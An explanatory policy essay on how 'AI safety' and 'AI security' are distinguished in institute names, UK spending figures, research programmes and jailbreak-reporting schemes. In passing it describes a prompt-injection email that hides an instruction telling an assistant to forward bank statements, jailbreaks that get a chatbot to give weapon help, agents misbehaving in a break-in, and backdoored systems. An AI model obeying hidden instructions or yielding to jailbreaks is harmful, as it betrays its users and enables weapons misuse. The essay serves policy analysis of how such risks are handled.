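Most of the tasks on the centre's list nevertheless concern national security. Its staff are to make voluntary agreements with AI developers and test models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". They are to look for backdoors and other covert behaviour in AI systems from adversary countries. They are also to represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation, a task that has little to do with testing models. The list doesn't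 mention accidents or bias.

Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, thinks the new name marks a real change, away from long-term risk and public accountability and towards innovation, speed and competition with other countries. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presents the opposite view, that the institute's core mission continues under another name. The list partly supports both views. Testing whether models can help with weapons continued, which supports MacKenzie's, but people would not usually expect a safety institute to oppose foreign regulation, which supports Carvao's.

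The American case is better evidence that a word can do political damage. Chris Sestito, who runs the AI security company HiddenLayer, told Axios in February 2025 that he feared people would come to see AI safety as a censorship issue, as they had with social media moderation. Lutnick's statement less than four months later suggests that Sestito was right to worry. Krueger has described how the broad meaning of "AI safety" exposed people worried about extinction to opposition aimed at people worried about bias, and the same may have happened to the institute's staff. But an administration that disliked regulation might have reorganised the institute whatever it was called. Sestito doubted that the renamings would change much, because he thought earlier efforts at regulation had been largely ineffective.

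### What "AI security" money buys

According to Axios, experts agree that AI security means protecting models from outside threats such as hacking, data breaches and poisoned training data. Someone who guards a company's model weights against theft works on AI security in this sense.

People also use "AI security" to mean protecting the users of AI products. For example, a thief might send you an email with a hidden instruction telling your AI assistant to forward your bank statements. This attack uses the model against you without altering it. Others mean the use of AI for attack and defence, as when a hospital uses AI agents to find weaknesses in its own network. In the British institute's name, "security" mostly means national security and protection from crime, so it covers a terrorist who asks a chatbot for help with a virus, even if the chatbot's own data and code are secure.

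Spending figures mix these meanings. The UK government's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists five sums under the heading "AI Security".

| Item | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | Using AI to detect and monitor biological threats |
| Biosurveillance and medicine | £65 million | Stronger monitoring, and medical countermeasures against dangerous pathogens |
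| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Testing AI systems and developing technical standards |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Using AI agents to improve cyber defences |
| Vulnerability centre | £70 million | Using AI tools to find weaknesses in infrastructure and the wider economy |

The five items add up to £415 million. About 55 percent, £230 million, pays for AI as a tool of defence. The institute, which studies the dangers of AI itself, receives 29 percent. The £65 million for monitoring and medicine would be useful against a new disease even if AI did not exist. None of the five is mainly for protecting models from theft, the meaning that Axios found experts agreed on.

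A month later, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gave a different total of £500 million for testing advanced AI, for AI-powered cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from an earlier spending review. This total and the previous month's cover some of the same items, so adding them would count some of the money twice.

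The 15-to-1 ratio between the £415 million and the £27 million for alignment research is not a reliable measure of how Britain divides its spending between AI security and AI safety. The institute's own £120 million could pay for either, since its staff work on alignment as well as on cyberattacks, and the £27 million includes money from outside the government. Anyone who wanted a true ratio would have to sort the institute's projects one by one into safety and security, and two careful people could get very different answers.

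Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite industry forecasts of up to $276 billion for the world market in AI assurance by 2030. These forecasts cover what companies might sell, from model evaluations to verification technology, so they are little help in estimating future research spending.

### Two American research programmes

Research funders have sometimes explicitly separated safety from security. Qi and colleagues, who argued that risk managers should name both aims, contrast two American programmes. The Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, paid for work on the safety of systems that use machine learning but excluded defence against adversaries. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for that defence through Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD).

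The division could keep work focused, because a reviewer who knows how to judge a failure rate may be a poor judge of whether an attacker could adapt to a new defence. Researchers with a pure security project could also apply elsewhere, at least for a while, although DARPA announced GARD in 2019 and NSF opened its programme only in 2023. The two agencies did not plan the division together.

Researchers whose projects span two agencies' remits are the most likely to lose out. Suppose an engineer wants to study why a delivery drone misjudges its landing spot, and suspects that fog and a printed pattern on the ground trigger the same weakness in its vision software. NSF might fund the work on fog and DARPA the work on the pattern. The engineer would need to study them together to find out whether one repair would fix both, but each agency could reasonably regard half of the proposal as the other's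 responsibility.

This gap is plausible, and it could be important because Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that training against attacks may also help with rare accidents. But confirming it would require a list of good proposals that neither agency would fund, which the programmes' rules alone can't provide. The rules do show that officials can use "safety" to exclude adversaries and distribute money accordingly. An applicant who assumed the broad meaning would have wasted a proposal, but could have discovered the mistake by reading the rules, since NSF stated the exclusion openly.

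### Medical devices and nuclear plants

Two older industries offer some evidence about what happens when people give security its own name. Qi and colleagues use both as precedents.

The US Food and Drug Administration had long required makers of medical devices to show that their products were safe. In 2014 it issued separate guidance on cybersecurity, in which it explicitly asked them to consider who else could send commands to a device. The safety requirement arguably covered this already, since a pacemaker that a stranger can reprogram is obviously unsafe, but a manufacturer could test a pacemaker for battery failures and faulty leads and conclude that it was safe without ever considering unauthorized access.

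Guidance is not binding, however. In 2022, eight years after the guidance, Congress passed a law requiring makers of connected devices to give the FDA their plans for finding and fixing vulnerabilities and a list of each device's software components. Naming the problem separately did not bring quick results, and it was not the only influence. Before 2014, researchers had publicly shown that they could tamper with insulin pumps by radio, which might have moved regulators whatever they called the problem. Still, the case is good evidence that a general duty to make products safe may not be enough to make manufacturers think about attackers.

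The nuclear industry had a different reason to keep the words apart. Countries found it easier to share safety methods than security methods. If negotiators treat the two subjects as one, officials who don't want to reveal when a plant's guards change shifts may also refuse to discuss how a cooling pump failed.

Russian, like Chinese, has one word for both safety and security, *bezopasnost* in Russian, so an offer to talk about safety can sound like a request to talk about security. A language with one word can still make the distinction by adding an adjective. The Russian texts of the International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, call nuclear security, roughly, "physical nuclear safety".

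Britain will soon face the same difficulty with AI. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a compact on AI safety, and the AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards for them to discuss. The institute used to be called the AI Safety Institute, but both names can be translated into Chinese using the same word, *anquan*, so some of the people it needs to persuade may not have noticed the change. But they may want to know whether a British proposal to share test results covers ordinary malfunctions or the methods testers use to break safeguards, because governments will be much more willing to share results about malfunctions.

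### Who receives a report of a jailbreak

Suppose a researcher called Maria finds a way of wording requests that makes a popular chatbot give detailed help with a weapon. She wants the company to fix the problem and pay her for finding it.

Her obvious choice is the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report security flaws. In ordinary software, the person who reads her report can usually find and correct the faulty code, but a jailbreak may have no faulty code behind it. For this reason, OpenAI put jailbreaks out of scope when it opened its bug bounty in April 2023, and asked people to report problems with the model's behaviour through a separate form. Anthropic announced in August 2024 that it would pay up to $15,000 for jailbreaks that worked across many subjects, but under a scheme for "model safety". Maria could therefore have earned nothing from OpenAI and up to $15,000 from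 Anthropic for much the same discovery.

Experts have disagreed about jailbreaks in the same way. Axios found that some count them as an AI safety matter, although a jailbreak is a deliberate attack on a safeguard. The label matters less than whether someone who can act on the report reads it. If the security team handles only faulty code and the safety team handles only accidental harm, each may assume that the other has dealt with Maria's report. The severity ratings that Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum proposed in 2026 could help whoever reads it judge how urgent it is, but they can't ensure that anyone reads it.

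Maria might go to the government instead. The 2023 policy paper suggested that the British institute could support a clear process for academics and the public to report harms and vulnerabilities in AI systems. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of mandatory incident reporting among ten critical gaps in the British framework. The institute's staff look for weaknesses in safeguards and share them with developers, but the institute is not a regulator. The committee warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when a company disagrees with the public assessment of a risk.

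According to the Prime Minister's Office, the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill requires organisations in fields such as health, energy and water to report serious attacks within 24 hours. If an intruder made a hospital's AI agent cancel 3,000 appointments, the hospital would have to report it by the next day. If the agent had instead misunderstood a receptionist's request, nobody would have attacked the hospital, and the rule would not clearly apply. Patients would miss the same appointments, and other hospitals with the same agent would need a warning at least as much. How the incident is classified could therefore determine whether anyone else finds out about it.

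The hospital may also not know within 24 hours which of these happened. Investigators of the Hugging Face break-in struggled to establish what the agents were trying to do, even with access to the agents' reasoning. If the rule required a report of any serious harm, whatever its cause, the hospital would not have to guess. British officials may be moving towards a similar approach. After the break-ins, according to Rough, the government announced an "agentic AI incident response capability", which *Computer Weekly* compared to first responders for cyberattacks. If the same team answers every call about a misbehaving agent, it can work out the cause afterwards.

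Responsibility for compensation is less settled. Qi and colleagues suggested that an American court might excuse a careful company whose safeguards a user had deliberately defeated. For Maria's jailbreak, much could depend on what the company knew. If a criminal discovered the wording first and used it the same day, the company could argue that it had done what anyone could expect. If Maria had reported it three months earlier and her message was still with the wrong team, that argument would be much weaker, because the company could have foreseen the attack. Confusion about which department handles jailbreaks might therefore cost the company money, though this effect is plausible rather than documented.

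The committee also lists inadequate liability and redress among its ten gaps. It doesn't seem to have suffered from mixing its terms. Its announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), has "security" in the headline, the inquiry's formal title has "AI adoption, safety and governance", and the report uses both words. The first gap it lists is the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds, which renaming an institute does not supply.

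The approaches that the committee thinks may be necessary include a crime of misusing a model to do harm and a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. The crime would apply to the person who used the jailbreak, and the duty to the company that had Maria's report. A government that thought of jailbreaks only as attacks might be content with the crime, and one that thought of them only as defective products might be content with the duty. The committee warns that either would have limitations on its own.
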